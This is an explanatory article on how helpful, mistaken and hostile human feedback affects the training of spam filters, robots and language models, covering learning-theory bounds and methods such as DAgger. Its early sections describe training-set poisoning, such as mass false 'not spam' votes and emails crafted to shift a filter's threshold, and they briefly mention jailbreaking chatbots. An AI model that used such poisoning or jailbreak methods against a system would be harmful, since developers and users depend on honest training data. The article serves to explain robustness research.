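# Cooperative and adversarial human feedback in training learned systems

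## Helpers, attackers and saboteurs: the kinds of human feedback

In machine learning, human feedback is information that people provide during a system's training and that changes how the system behaves afterwards. It may be a label on an email, a push on a robot's arm or a vote for one chatbot answer over another. Developers use it when they cannot express what they want as a formula, as is usual with household robots and chatbots. The system being trained, the *learner*, can be a classifier (a program that sorts inputs into categories, such as a spam filter), a robot's control policy (the rule that turns sensor readings into movements) or a language model.

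Most people who give feedback want the learner to do well. Others try to break it, because a developer pays them to look for faults, because they stand to gain, or for fun. Feedback from either group can make the learner better or worse.

### How training works, and where people come in

In the simplest case, supervised learning, developers start from a set of examples, each an input x with an answer y. The learner has adjustable numbers, its parameters θ. A loss function ℓ measures how far the learner's answer on x lies from y, and training is a search for parameters that make the total loss small. Zhu, Singla and colleagues (2018), in *An Overview of Machine Teaching*, write a standard version like this:

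θ̂ = the θ that minimises Σ ℓ(x, y, θ) + λ‖θ‖²

The sum runs over the training set. The last term, with weight λ, penalises large parameters, which keeps the learner from fitting every quirk of the data. The formula doesn't include who supplied the examples, so a given pair (x, y) moves the parameters in the same way whether it came from a helper or an attacker.

People can intervene in training at several points. *Understanding the Relationship between Interactions and Outcomes in Human-in-the-Loop Machine Learning*, by Cui, Koppol and colleagues, gives the example of a warehouse robot that puts goods on shelves. A person can choose the robot's inputs by deciding which goods it encounters and where its arm starts. She can place a box herself for the robot to copy (a demonstration) or shift the arm to a better grip halfway through (a correction). She can also label the objects in the camera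 image, rate a finished placement, or rank several placements. *Human-Interactive Robot Learning*, by Baraka, Idrees and colleagues, lists demonstration, correction, evaluation and ranking as the four main teaching signals, and mentions the choice of starting state as a further one. A person can also disturb the robot by tugging at the box to make it fall, which is not on that list.

It matters whether the system or the person giving feedback chooses the cases. *Mapping out the Space of Human Feedback for Reinforcement Learning* (Metz, Lindner and colleagues, 2024) separates feedback that a system requests from feedback that people volunteer. When the system requests feedback, developers know how it selected the cases. Volunteers choose for themselves what to rate. A user who bothers to press a chatbot's thumbs-down button probably has a strong opinion of that answer, and the answers that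 nobody rated may be quite different.

Language models commonly learn from human feedback indirectly, through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Casper, Davies and colleagues, 2023) breaks this method into three steps. First, people judge samples of the model's output, often by *preference comparison*, which means choosing the better of two outputs. For example, a rater might read two replies to a complaint about a late parcel and pick the more courteous one. Developers then fit a *reward model*, a second model that learns from these judgements to score outputs. It might give 1.8 to a courteous reply that no rater has read and 0.3 to a curt one. Finally, developers adjust the language model so that its outputs score higher, often with a penalty for drifting too far from the model they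 started with. A rater's mistake about one reply therefore affects the scores used to train the language model on replies she never saw.

### Is the person hostile, and is the report true?

The phrase "cooperative or adversarial" combines two distinctions. The first is whether the person is trying to make the learner succeed or fail. The second is whether the report, meaning the label, rating or recorded outcome that enters the training data, is true. Zhu and colleagues define an "honest" teacher as one who must pair every input with its correct label and a "lying" teacher as one who may pair it with any label, and they treat whether the teacher is a friend or a foe as a separate dimension. Combining the two distinctions gives four cases, illustrated here with an office spam filter.

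| | The report is true | The report is false |
|---|---|---|
| **Wants the learner to succeed** | *Helper*: an employee marks a lottery scam as spam. | *Mistaken friend*: an employee marks as spam a newsletter that she signed up for and forgot. |
| **Wants the learner to fail** | *Attacker*: a tester disguises a scam as a delivery notice, gets it past the filter, then files it as spam. | *Saboteur*: a spammer opens fifty accounts and marks his own advertising "not spam". |

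Cooperative feedback is any feedback from the upper row of the table, whether or not it is true. Adversarial feedback comes from the attacker, and malicious feedback comes from the saboteur. The literature uses these terms more loosely. *Learning from data in the mixed adversarial non-adversarial case* (Ju, Xu and colleagues, 2022) applies "adversarial" to both difficult inputs and flipped labels. None of the paper's simulated "troll" users combines difficult inputs with reliably true labels, as the attacker in the table does.

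The attacker is useful even though the tester wanted the filter to fail. The disguised scam that got through gives the developer a *counterexample*, an input on which the learner's current answer is wrong, together with the right answer. The loss on this pair is high, whereas the loss on the hundredth lottery scam is close to zero, so adding the disguised scam to the training set contributes far more to the next round of training. The tester's and developer's goals conflict only on this one email, because the developer cares about the filter that will be running next month.

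Training on an attacker's input depends on having the true label, which a developer can get without trusting the attacker. A second person can label whatever the attacker writes. In robotics, a physical outcome may provide the label. In *Robot Learning via Human Adversarial Games* (Duan, Wang and colleagues, 2019), people tried to pull objects out of a simulated gripper, and the simulator recorded whether each object stayed or fell. Intentions are harder to control than labels, since at least one participant who was told to make the robot fail ended up wanting to help it.

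Correctly labelled examples can still do harm, because an attacker also chooses which inputs reach the training set. If every message about parcels is a scam, the filter may well learn to block parcel notices, although each label is correct. Zhu and colleagues describe a roughly similar attack on a spam filter that keeps adjusting its threshold as legitimate mail changes. Someone who knows the algorithm sends specially designed emails until the threshold has moved far enough to let certain spam through. They class this as training-set poisoning, a term that covers tampering with inputs as well as with labels. The distinction between attacker and saboteur is therefore clear for a single example but less clear for a whole dataset, and a developer has to check the make-up of the set as well as its labels.

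Poisoning differs from an attack on a finished system, which leaves the model's parameters unchanged. Zhu and colleagues give the example of someone altering a few pixels in an image of a stop sign so that a classifier already in use misclassifies it as a yield sign. The altered image becomes feedback only if a developer obtains it, labels it "stop sign" and retrains the classifier on it.

Mistakes by well-meaning raters are in some ways the harder problem, because nothing about the raters gives cause for suspicion. Casper and colleagues explain that these raters can err because they hurry, lose focus, see only part of what happened, or are won over by a confident tone. For example, a rater who cannot read code might prefer whichever of two programs has tidier comments, and the reward model would then learn to reward tidy comments. Asking more raters helps only if their errors differ. Casper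 and colleagues warn that mistakes can be correlated across annotators, and a majority vote will preserve a mistake that the majority makes.

Even a helpful teacher can have good reason to give a false label. Suppose the learner fits a line through the origin, y = θx, with the penalty from the formula above, and the teacher wants it to learn a slope of 1. From a single example, the fitted slope is xy / (x² + λ). With λ = 1, the true example (1, 1) gives a slope of ½, because the penalty shrinks the estimate towards zero, while the false example (1, 2) gives exactly 1. Zhu and colleagues use this calculation to show that what an example teaches depends on the learner that receives it. The method requires exact knowledge of the learner, since with λ = 2 the same false example gives a slope of ⅔. Few human raters have such knowledge of the system they are rating, so in practice a false label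 from a helpful rater is nearly always an error.

### The cooperating supervisor

Human-in-the-loop learning, in which people supply data or judgements while the system trains, developed around the upper row of the table. Duan and colleagues complained in 2019 that its algorithms rested on a "strong assumption of a cooperating human supervisor", and researchers' definitions often reflect this assumption. Cui and colleagues define the human teacher's task as providing data that supports the learner. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) describes explicit feedback as pedagogical, meaning that people give it to teach a reward function (a rule that assigns a value to each piece of behaviour). Metz and colleagues, after surveying 141 papers, list the intentions behind human feedback as evaluating, instructing, describing, or none in particular. They call the list exhaustive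 for human-AI interaction, but it does not include wanting the agent to fail. *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types* (2025) still defines demonstrations with the general assumption that they are optimal by the demonstrator's own standards.

Designers had reasons to assume that the person giving feedback was trying to help. A demonstration is evidence of what someone wants only under some assumption about how that person behaves. If a robot's owner puts the wine glasses on the top shelf, and the designers assume that she is doing her best, the robot can infer that glasses belong there. If she might equally well be showing it the worst possible place, the robot can learn nothing from the demonstration without further information. The assumption is also reasonable in a laboratory, where the people giving demonstrations usually want the project to succeed.

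People in public spaces do not always cooperate with robots. In *Escaping from Children's Abuse of Social Robots*, Suehiro, Kanda and colleagues observed children persistently obstructing a robot, and at times kicking or punching it. Duan and colleagues cited this line of research as a reason not to count on collaboration. Delivery robots have since brought the problem to many more streets. According to The Business Times' *This robot will deliver your food, if it doesn’t get smashed first* (2026), Americans have kicked and tipped them over throughout 2026, and a man in Miami tried to throw one off a bridge. Not all of this is hostile. Avride, a manufacturer whose robots received some of this treatment in Philadelphia, told Fox News (*MAN VS MACHINE*) that some people step in front of a robot to "test" how it reacts, and that it expects such a phase wherever robots are new. Chatbot users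 do something similar when they try to talk a model out of its restrictions, which is called jailbreaking. Casper and colleagues noted in 2023 that RLHF had not made models robust to it.

An analyst cited by The Business Times estimates that about 5,000 delivery robots operate in the United States, mostly without incident. Attackers are a minority of the people a deployed system meets, so a robot prepared only for kicks would be poorly prepared for most of its work.

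Uncooperative people raise two separate problems. The system has to keep working when they interact with it. If it also keeps learning from its users, their input becomes training data, and it needs a way to judge whose input to trust. Casper and colleagues expect cost to push companies towards free data from users, some of it biased or poisoned. Baraka and colleagues observe that current algorithms often treat teachers as static, reliable sources. They want robots that can cope with dangerous instructions, both from intentional bad actors and from well-intentioned users who make mistakes. Duan and colleagues instead asked whether a robot could benefit from people's hostility.

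Developers have to divide people's time between demonstrating tasks and attacking the system. Demonstrations need a teacher who can do the task and, as Baraka and colleagues point out, they cover a limited range of situations. Attackers look for situations outside that range, but a successful attack may reveal little about what the learner should have done instead. With a spam filter, the correct answer is clear, since a message that is wrongly in the inbox belongs in the spam folder. If a robot drops a box, however, the failure shows that its grip was bad but not which other grip would work. A chatbot is closer to the robot, because knowing that one reply was harmful does not supply a good one. Casper and colleagues suggest that feedback data should ideally resemble what the system will encounter in use, with extra weight on cases that are difficult for the reward model. Ordinary cooperative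 users are a natural source for most of this data, and attackers for the difficult cases.

### Robustness, distribution shift and carry-over

*Robustness* is how well performance holds up under disturbance, attack or unfamiliar input. For example, a robust grip still holds the box when someone jogs the robot's arm. Baraka and colleagues use the word more narrowly. They mean that small variations in what people teach should not produce large variations in what the robot learns, which doesn't guarantee that the robot will keep hold of the box.

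*Distribution shift* is a difference between the inputs a learner receives in training and those it receives in use. The warehouse robot, for example, faces a distribution shift when the warehouse receives products that were not in the catalogue it trained on. Cui and colleagues distinguish testing performance, on new inputs of the same sort as the training data, from generalization performance, on inputs of a significantly different sort. Good testing performance is no evidence of good generalization performance. Attackers can also cause a distribution shift by changing their methods once the old ones stop working.

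*Carry-over* is the part of a robustness gain that persists on inputs or attackers absent from training. Suppose the office spam filter stops 30 of every 100 disguised scams, whoever writes them. After the developers retrain it on the tester's successful disguises, it stops 90 of every 100 new scams by the same tester but only 45 of every 100 by a stranger. The gain is 60 points against the tester and 15 against the stranger, so a quarter of it carries over to a new attacker. A developer who checked the repair with only the tester would overestimate the filter's protection against strangers by 45 points.

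## How fast a learner learns from a helpful, a random and a hostile teacher

Learning theorists have worked out, in a simplified setting, how much the choice of examples affects the number a learner needs. The learner starts with a list of possible rules, called a *class*, and one of them, the target, is right. A teacher who knows the target supplies examples with true labels, and the theorist counts how many the learner needs to find the target. A hostile teacher must also give true labels, so he can slow the learner only by picking the examples that help least.

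Two simplified spam filters illustrate this. In one office, exactly one of 1,000 senders is a scammer, and each rule in the class blocks exactly one sender, so there are 1,000 rules. In another office, every email has a suspicion score from 1 to 1,000, and emails that score above some cut-off are spam. The cut-off can be any whole number from 0 (all emails are spam) to 1,000 (none are), so there are 1,001 rules.

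### The fewest examples a helpful teacher needs

Goldman and Kearns (1992), in *On the Complexity of Teaching*, measured the best that a helpful teacher can do. A set of labelled examples teaches a rule if no other rule in the class fits all of them. The *teaching dimension* of a class is the size of the smallest such set for the rule that is hardest to teach:

TD(H) = max over rules c in H of min { |T| : c is the only rule in H that fits T }

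Here H is the class and |T| is the number of examples in the set T. The scammer class has a teaching dimension of 1, because one email labelled as spam is enough to identify the scammer who sent it. The cut-off class has a teaching dimension of 2. If the cut-off is 700, the teacher shows a legitimate email with a score of 700 and a spam email with a score of 701, and no other cut-off fits both.

These numbers would mean little if the teacher and learner could agree on a code, such as letting an email with a score of 312 stand for rule number 312, whatever its label. Goldman and Kearns prevent this by requiring the examples to lead *any* learner to the target, as long as it only considers rules that fit them. This requirement can greatly increase the number of examples needed. Suppose the first office might have no scammer, which adds a 1,001st rule, "block nobody". To teach that rule, the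 teacher has to clear all 1,000 senders one by one, because a learner could still suspect anyone who was left out. Adding this rule therefore raises the teaching dimension from 1 to 1,000.

A learner that blocked nobody until it saw a scam would need no examples to learn the rule "block nobody". Zhu and colleagues describe teaching models like this, where the teacher and the learner share an order of preference among the rules, so the teacher only has to exclude the rules they both rank above the target.

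Most training data is not planned by a teacher. Zhu and colleagues compare three ways of locating a cut-off between 0 and 1 to within 0.001. A teacher needs two examples. A learner that chooses which points to ask about needs around 10 labels, because each answer halves the remaining interval. A learner given random examples needs about 1,000, because the gap between neighbouring examples shrinks only in proportion to their number. In the scammer's office, a learner that watched random mail would also wait for about 1,000 emails on average before seeing one from the scammer, if all senders write equally often.

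### Proposals and counterexamples

Developers usually release a system, hear about a mistake and release a new version, rather than plan all of the training in advance. Dana Angluin introduced a simple model of this cycle in 1988. In each round, the learner proposes a rule. This proposal is called an *equivalence query* because the learner is in effect asking whether the rule is equivalent to the target. The teacher accepts the rule if it is correct and otherwise returns a counterexample with its true label. Braverman, Livni and colleagues (2026) returned to the model in *Learning from Equivalence Queries, Revisited*, motivated by today's deployed systems, such as a language model that developers revise after users flag particular responses.

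They use a class like the scammer's to show how pessimistic the model can be. Suppose the filter may only propose rules from the class, so it always blocks exactly one sender. If it blocks sender 17 and the scammer is sender 402, it is wrong about only those two senders. A helpful teacher reports the scam from 402, and the filter is right from then on. A hostile teacher reports that 17 is legitimate, which removes one suspect out of 1,000. He can give 999 such counterexamples before a single suspect remains. A random teacher picks between the two mistakes by coin toss, so he identifies the scammer half the time. The expected number of counterexamples is then at most 1 + ½ + ¼ + …, or about 2.

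With the cut-offs, the speed of learning depends a lot on how the learner chooses its proposals. Suppose the filter always proposes the lowest cut-off that fits the examples so far, starting from 0, and the true cut-off is 1,000. A hostile teacher can give 1,000 counterexamples, starting with a legitimate email with a score of 1, then one with a score of 2, and so on. A helpful teacher needs only one counterexample, a legitimate email with a score of 1,000. If the teacher picks at random among the filter's mistakes, the expected number of counterexamples is 1 + ½ + ⅓ + … + 1/1,000, or about 7.5.

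The filter can instead propose the middle of the remaining cut-offs, starting with 500. A spam email that scores 500 or less shows that the cut-off is below 500, and a legitimate email that scores more than 500 shows that it is above 500. Whichever counterexample the teacher chooses, it rules out at least half of the remaining candidates. The 1,001 candidates shrink to at most 500, 250, 125, 62, 31, 15, 7, 3 and then 1. Even a hostile teacher can therefore give at most nine counterexamples before the filter proposes the right cut-off.

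| Counterexamples for the hardest target | Helpful teacher | Random teacher | Hostile teacher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scammer; the filter must block exactly one sender | 1 | about 2 | 999 |
| Scammer; the filter may propose blocking nobody | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Cut-off; the filter proposes the lowest that fits | 1 | about 7.5 | 1,000 |
| Cut-off; the filter proposes the middle | 2 | at most 9 | 9 |

Even the best possible learner can learn faster from a helpful teacher than from a random or hostile one. Kumar, Chen and Singla, in *Teaching via Best-Case Counterexamples in the Learning-with-Equivalence-Queries Paradigm*, studied a harder version of the cut-off problem, in which each input has d scores, each with n possible values, and the learner doesn't know which score matters. A hostile teacher can make any learner need at least on the order of d + log n counterexamples, and with a random teacher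 any learner needs at least on the order of log d. A helpful teacher needs to give only one, if the learner picks its proposals in a suitable order and the teacher knows that order.

### Why the scammer is hard to find and the cut-off is easy

Halving works whenever the learner can propose the majority vote of the remaining rules, which gives each input the label that most of them give it. Any counterexample to the majority vote eliminates at least half of those rules. For the cut-offs, the majority vote is the middle cut-off, which belongs to the class. For the scammer, 999 of the 1,000 rules let any given sender through, so the majority vote blocks nobody, and no rule in the class does that.

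If the filter may propose "block nobody", even though that rule is outside the class, the hostile teacher can no longer slow it down. The proposal's only mistake is to let the scammer's email through, so the teacher has to reveal that email. Chase and Freitag (2019) make the same point in *Bounds in Query Learning*. They also measure how much staying within the class can slow a learner. Their *consistency dimension* is the smallest number c such that, for every labelling outside the class, some c inputs are enough to show that no rule in the class matches it. For the cut-offs c is 2, because a spam email with a lower score than a legitimate one shows that no cut-off fits. For the scammer c is 1,000, because "block nobody" agrees with some rule in the class on any 999 senders. A hostile teacher can always force a learner that must stay within the class to make at least c proposals, which for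 the scammer means 999 wrong ones and then the right one.

Braverman and colleagues give reasons why learners often can't step outside the class. Developers usually update the parameters of a fixed architecture, which can only express certain rules. A majority vote can also be incoherent. Suppose a system is learning how a user ranks three films, and three rankings remain possible: A-B-C, B-C-A and C-A-B. Two of the three put A above B, two put B above C, and two put C above A. The majority vote is therefore circular, and a user would rightly reject it.

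The number of rules is a poor guide to difficulty. The two offices have almost the same number, yet when the learner may propose anything, a hostile teacher can force one counterexample in the scammer's office and nine in the other. The *Littlestone dimension*, named after Nick Littlestone, explains the difference. It is based on a game in which an opponent asks the learner to label one input after another and declares every answer wrong. The opponent can continue as long as some rule in the class fits all the labels he has declared. His plan is a tree in which each node is an input and each of its two branches is a label, and the next question depends on the branch. The Littlestone dimension is the greatest depth d of a complete tree in which every path from top to bottom fits some rule in the class.

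For the scammer, the number is 1. Once the opponent has asked about a sender and declared him the scammer, only one rule remains, so every later question has only one possible answer. For the cut-offs, the number is 9, which the opponent achieves by always asking about the middle of the remaining range.

Chase and Freitag restate Littlestone's result that, for a set of rules with Littlestone dimension d, a learner free to propose anything needs at most d + 1 proposals, and a hostile teacher can force that many. For each input, the learner compares the rules that label it "spam" with the rules that label it "legitimate" and chooses the label whose group has the larger Littlestone dimension. If a counterexample proves that label wrong, only the other group remains, and its dimension is lower than d. The two groups cannot both have dimension d, because placing the input above their two trees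 would then make a tree of depth d + 1.

### Random and symmetric counterexamples

If a learner can propose only rules from a class of n, a hostile teacher can force it to make on the order of n proposals in the worst case. Angluin and Dohrn (2017), in *The Power of Random Counterexamples*, replaced the hostile teacher with one who draws counterexamples at random from a known probability distribution. Their learner needs at most log₂ n random counterexamples in expectation, or about 10 for 1,000 rules. Bhatia (2018), in *Simple and Fast Algorithms for Interactive Machine Learning with Random Counter-examples*, argues that in most practical applications the teacher does not try to hinder learning. Bhatia's simpler learner proposes the rule in the class closest to the majority vote. Each random counterexample then eliminates at least a quarter of the remaining rules on average, which gives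 a somewhat weaker guarantee of about 24 counterexamples for 1,000 rules.

Chase, Freitag and Reyzin improved on this in *Applications of Littlestone dimension to query learning and to compression* (2023), showing that 2d random counterexamples are enough in expectation, however many rules the class contains. For the scammer this gives 2, the same as the coin toss.

The coin toss treats both mistakes as equally likely, but in a real office some people write far more than others. If the filter blocks a busy colleague, someone will probably complain long before the scammer's rare email arrives. The filter does better if it first blocks the sender who writes least, because its other mistake, letting the scammer through, is then at least as likely to be noticed. This strategy fails if nobody writes least, which can happen when the list of senders is infinite. Braverman and colleagues show that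 no single limit on the expected number of rounds then holds for every target, although d is still 1.

Their main result extends the guarantee from random teachers to a much larger group. They call a source of counterexamples *symmetric* if swapping the proposed rule h and the target c makes no difference to the probability of each counterexample:

CE(h, c | history) = CE(c, h | history)

A random teacher is symmetric, and so is a tester who goes through a fixed checklist and reports the first item on which the filter fails. The hostile teacher in the scammer's office is not symmetric, because he always returns the sender whom the filter blocked, and swapping the rules would change his report. Braverman and colleagues prove that, for any finite class and any symmetric source, a learner that guesses only rules from the class can find the target in an expected number of rounds on the order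 of d. They also construct a symmetric source for which no learner can improve on that order.

The proof uses the fact that two opposing groups of rules cannot both have dimension d. Suppose a counterexample is wasted if the dimension is still d afterwards. Take two rules h and c and an input x on which they disagree. If x is wasted when the learner proposes h and the target is c, then it is not wasted when the learner proposes c and the target is h. A symmetric source returns x with the same probability in both situations. If W(h, c) is the chance of waste when the learner proposes h and the target is c, it follows that

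W(h, c) + W(c, h) ≤ 1

If the learner knows the probability distribution that the target comes from, it can draw its proposal from the same distribution. Each pair of proposal and target is then as likely as the reverse pair, and the chance of a wasted round is at most one half. In reality the learner doesn't know the distribution, but by von Neumann's minimax theorem, a learner that can achieve this bound against every known distribution also has a single randomised strategy that achieves it against every target. The dimension therefore drops with a probability of at least one half in each round, and it can drop only d times.

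The learner has to know how the source behaves. Suppose a tester checks the 1,000 senders in alphabetical order and reports the first one that the filter gets wrong. A filter that starts by blocking the first name and works down the list could need 999 reports, each of which clears one more person. If it starts with the last name instead, the first report identifies the scammer, unless the filter has already blocked him. Braverman and colleagues list learning from a source that is not fully known as a problem for future research.

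Users may also report mostly one kind of mistake, because they notice scams in their inbox but seldom look through the junk folder. In the scammer's office this would help, since the first report would identify the scammer. If the only complaints came from people whose mail the filter had blocked, each complaint would clear one innocent sender, and the filter could need 999 rounds even though everybody was trying to help. A developer who relies on user reports should therefore ask which mistakes users can see.

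### When users only flag an answer as wrong

When a user flags an error without correcting it, the learner receives the input it got wrong but not the correct label. Braverman and colleagues call this *bandit feedback*. A flag gives the learner as much information as a correction only when there are two possible labels. If a system sorts mail among ten departments and a user flags an email as misdirected, nine departments are still possible.

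With k labels and a symmetric source, the expected number of rounds is at most on the order of d · k · log k, and for some classes no learner can do better. Those classes contain about k^d rules, so the logarithm of the number of candidates starts at about d · log k. Each flag eliminates only one of the k labels for that input, which reduces the logarithm by about 1/k on average. Dividing d · log k by 1/k gives the bound. For ten labels, k · log k is about 23 (constant factors aside), so a developer could need many times more flags than corrections. For a chatbot, which can give an almost unlimited number of replies, the bound is too large to be useful.

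Learning is even slower when a complaint comes without an example. Kumar and colleagues consider a teacher who only says whether the whole rule is right or wrong. The learner may then have to try all 1,001 cut-offs. A developer who can't get corrections from users should at least record the input that prompted each complaint.

### From rounds of learning to a working system

All these results count the rounds until the learner has exactly the right rule, but a learner can be far from finishing and still be correct nearly all the time. In the scammer's office, every wrong proposal misjudges just two of the 1,000 senders. If all senders write equally often, the filter is right about 99.8% of emails on its first day and is no better after 900 rounds with a hostile teacher. Bhatia also studied a learner that can stop when its error rate falls below a chosen level ε. The expected number of random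 counterexamples it needs grows at most in proportion to 1/ε times a logarithm that depends on the number of rules and the permitted risk of failure. This holds for any strategy the learner uses to pick among the rules that still fit.

A system with a low error rate can still perform badly under attack. For example, an email filter may be right 99.8% of the time but let through every email from one scammer. If the scammer discovers this and sends 500 emails, the filter's accuracy will fall sharply even though the filter has not changed.

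The guarantees also require true labels and a target rule that is in the class. Suppose the cut-off is 700 and someone falsely labels an email with a score of 300 as spam. The filter discards every cut-off from 300 upwards, including the right one, and later true labels can only eliminate more of the wrong cut-offs that remain. If spam does not follow a cut-off at all, true labels will eventually eliminate every rule. Real systems are less brittle because developers usually train them to reduce total error rather than to fit every label. But a neural network keeps no list of surviving rules, so nothing guarantees that it will still handle last month's counterexamples correctly after training on this month's.

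The figures for helpful teachers assume that the teacher is very skilled. *Teaching an Active Learner with Contrastive Examples* (Wang, Singla and Chen, 2021) studies a learner that chooses which inputs to ask about while a teacher adds one extra example each time. A teacher who plans perfectly and can choose any example never slows the learner down, but one who always picks the example that eliminates the most rules at that moment can leave the learner worse off than it would be alone, because each extra example also changes what the learner asks next. Few people can plan a lesson around a machine's future questions. Zhu and colleagues suggest that the machine could instead explain what a good lesson looks like. For example, it could tell someone teaching a cut-off of 0.3 to show it a negative example at 0.29 and a positive one at 0.31.

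Hostile people may still be useful to developers, despite the 999 rounds. The hostile teacher in the theory already knows all the learner's mistakes and reveals the least useful one. An attacker hired to break the filter has to find unknown mistakes, and the theory does not count the effort this takes. In the scammer's office, a wrong filter misjudges two senders in 1,000, so with ordinary mail a mistake turns up about once in 500 emails. Two random counterexamples therefore take about 1,000 emails to collect, no fewer than the learner would need if it just watched the mail. Counterexamples save time only when someone can find them faster than chance, as a skilled attacker may.

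Paid attackers can still resemble the hostile teacher if the developer pays them for each success. Someone who has found one disguise that fools the filter can earn more by submitting twenty slight variations of it than by looking for a new one. All twenty would be correctly labeled counterexamples, but the filter would learn very little from them after the first few.

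## Training with a helper: demonstrations, corrections and graded errors

A robot's mistakes change what it faces next. If it grips a box badly, it then has to handle a slipping box, which may be unlike anything in its training data. A spam filter doesn't have this problem, because misjudging one email doesn't change the next. For learners like the robot, a helper's answers are therefore most useful when they cover the situations that the learner gets itself into, and the methods below differ mainly in how well they do this.

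### Why copying goes wrong

The simplest method is to copy demonstrations. A person performs the task, usually by steering the robot remotely, while the system records the camera images, the joint positions and the person's action at each moment. Developers then use supervised learning to train the policy to predict the person's action from the images and joint positions, so nobody has to write down the goal.

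Demonstrations alone can easily get a robot to succeed half of the time, but it is very hard to make it succeed every time, according to *π∗0.6* (2025), a post by the robotics company Physical Intelligence about its own system.

Small mistakes can compound when a system learns from demonstrations. Suppose a robot learns to carry a tray of glasses from recordings of a skilled waiter. The waiter keeps the tray level, so the recordings contain no tilted trays. When the robot tilts the tray slightly, it has no example to follow, and its next action is likely to be worse.

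Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, analysed how fast such errors can add up. Suppose the task has T steps, and the policy picks the wrong action with probability ε in the situations that the demonstrator visits. In the worst case, the policy never gets back to a familiar situation after its first mistake and gets every remaining step wrong. A first mistake at step t then leads to T − t + 1 mistakes in total. The chance that the first mistake comes at step t is at most ε, so the expected number of mistakes is at most

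ε · [T + (T − 1) + … + 1] = ε · T(T + 1)/2

With an error rate of 0.1% and 100 steps, this is about 5. Ross and colleagues use the simpler bound T²ε, which gives 10. Doubling the length of the task roughly quadruples either figure. If the policy has the same error rate in the situations it reaches itself, the expected number of mistakes is Tε, or 0.1, and doubling the length only doubles it.

The policy makes an average of 5 mistakes per run, but about 90 runs out of 100 have none. In the other 10, it goes wrong at some point and makes about 50 mistakes on average. A developer who watches a few successful runs may see no sign of the problem.

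In many tasks, errors do less harm than in the worst case. A robot that misses a spot while wiping a table can carry on. Developers can reduce the number of decisions too. The model that *RL Token* (Xu, Springenberg and colleagues, 2026) builds on plans 50 movements for each second and may carry out the first 20 before it looks again. A one-minute task then takes 150 decisions instead of 3,000, although each decision is harder. Developers can also disturb the demonstrators on purpose, so that the recordings include recoveries.

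### Labelling the situations the learner reaches

Ross and colleagues proposed DAgger (short for "dataset aggregation"), an algorithm that collects labels where the learner needs them. The first policy learns from ordinary demonstrations. It then performs the task, and the expert labels each situation it reaches with the action she would have taken. If the robot tilts the tray, for example, the label is the movement that levels it. Developers add the new pairs to the old data, train another policy on everything and repeat the cycle, then keep the policy that does best in validation. Early policies can make mistakes that lead to situations later policies will never reach, so the expert may at first control some of the steps herself.

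To see why mistakes then grow only in proportion to T, imagine that the learner performs the first t steps and the expert finishes the task. If the expert takes over one step later, the learner chooses one more action. Let u be the most that a single wrong action can add to the total cost when an expert handles everything afterwards. On average, the later handover adds at most u times the learner's error rate at that step. Moving the handover from the start of the task to the end takes T such moves, so if ε is the learner's average error rate, its total cost exceeds the expert's by at most

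u · T · ε

If a wrong action affects only the step on which it happens, u is 1 and the bound is 0.1 for the example above. If a mistake takes five steps to put right, the bound is 0.5. But if a mistake drops the glasses and ruins the rest of the task, u can be as large as T, which gives a bound of 10, the same as for copying. DAgger's advantage over copying therefore depends on whether an expert could recover from the learner's mistakes.

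The guarantee has other conditions. The policy has to match the expert in a wider range of situations than a policy that only copies demonstrations, so its ε may be higher. The number of rounds in the theorem also grows roughly in proportion to uT, which could mean a hundred rounds of labelling for a hundred-step task even when u is 1. DAgger did better than earlier methods in Ross and colleagues' tests on a racing game and Super Mario Bros. The expert in the Mario test was a planning program, so labelling fatigue was not a factor there.

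### Taking over when the robot is about to fail

People find it awkward to label actions without being in control. An expert watching a robot drift off course would have to keep naming movements that have no effect on what she sees. HG-DAgger, a "human-gated" variant, lets her take the controls when the robot is doing badly and hand them back once it has recovered. Each takeover is a short demonstration that begins in a situation the robot's own actions led to.

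The operator decides when to step in, so she may correct the wrong part of the task. Physical Intelligence gives the example of a robot that picks up an espresso machine's portafilter, the handled basket that holds the coffee, at a bad angle. The robot struggles only later, when it tries to insert the portafilter. An operator who takes over at that point shows the robot how to complete the insertion after a bad grasp, but doesn't correct the grasp itself.

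A helper's corrections may also be poor. *ROVE* (2026) reports that human takeovers of humanoid robots are often clumsy, because the operator must control a whole body and two dexterous hands, and that a policy trained to copy them can learn hesitant or mistaken movements. Many recent systems therefore treat corrections as suggestions. The robot also practises, and the results help determine which actions it keeps.

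### Corrections combined with practice

Luo, Xu and colleagues (2024) used this approach in *Precise and Dexterous Robotic Manipulation via Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning* to teach robot arms tasks such as pushing a memory card into a motherboard. In their system, HIL-SERL, an operator first collects examples, typically about 200 of success and 1,000 of failure, to train a classifier that detects success. The operator then records 20 to 30 demonstrations. After that the robot practises, and the operator takes over with a 3D mouse when it gets stuck or is about to make a mistake.

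HIL-SERL keeps demonstrations in one store and the robot's own experience in another, and puts corrections in both. Each training batch draws equally from the two stores, so human actions continue to influence training however long the robot practises. The system estimates how likely each action is to lead to success and shifts the policy towards actions with high estimates. A clumsy correction can therefore help the robot find a solution without the robot permanently copying it.

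Luo and colleagues report success in all 100 test trials on each individual task, after 1 to 2.5 hours of training for most tasks and six hours for fitting a timing belt. Policies that only copied people had an average success rate of 49.7%. For most tasks the comparison was roughly fair, because both methods used the same number of episodes and a similar number of human takeovers. In two fast tasks, knocking a block out of a Jenga tower with a whip and flipping an object in a pan, the copying policies learned from demonstrations alone. A perfect score over 100 trials is still compatible with a true failure rate of up to about 3%.

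To measure what the corrections added, Luo and colleagues removed them on three tasks and supplied 200 demonstrations instead of the usual 20 or so. Success fell from 100% to 48% on the memory card task and to zero on assembling part of a car dashboard, but stayed at 100% on the pan task. On the two assembly tasks, a modest number of well-placed corrections helped more than a tenfold increase in demonstrations.

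The timing and length of takeovers also affect learning. Luo and colleagues found that robots improved faster when the operator made specific corrections and otherwise left them to explore. They warn against repeated long takeovers that end in success, because the system then overestimates how promising the robot's situation was. For example, if an operator steps in every time a tray tilts and prevents a spill, the system may rate a tilted tray as harmless.

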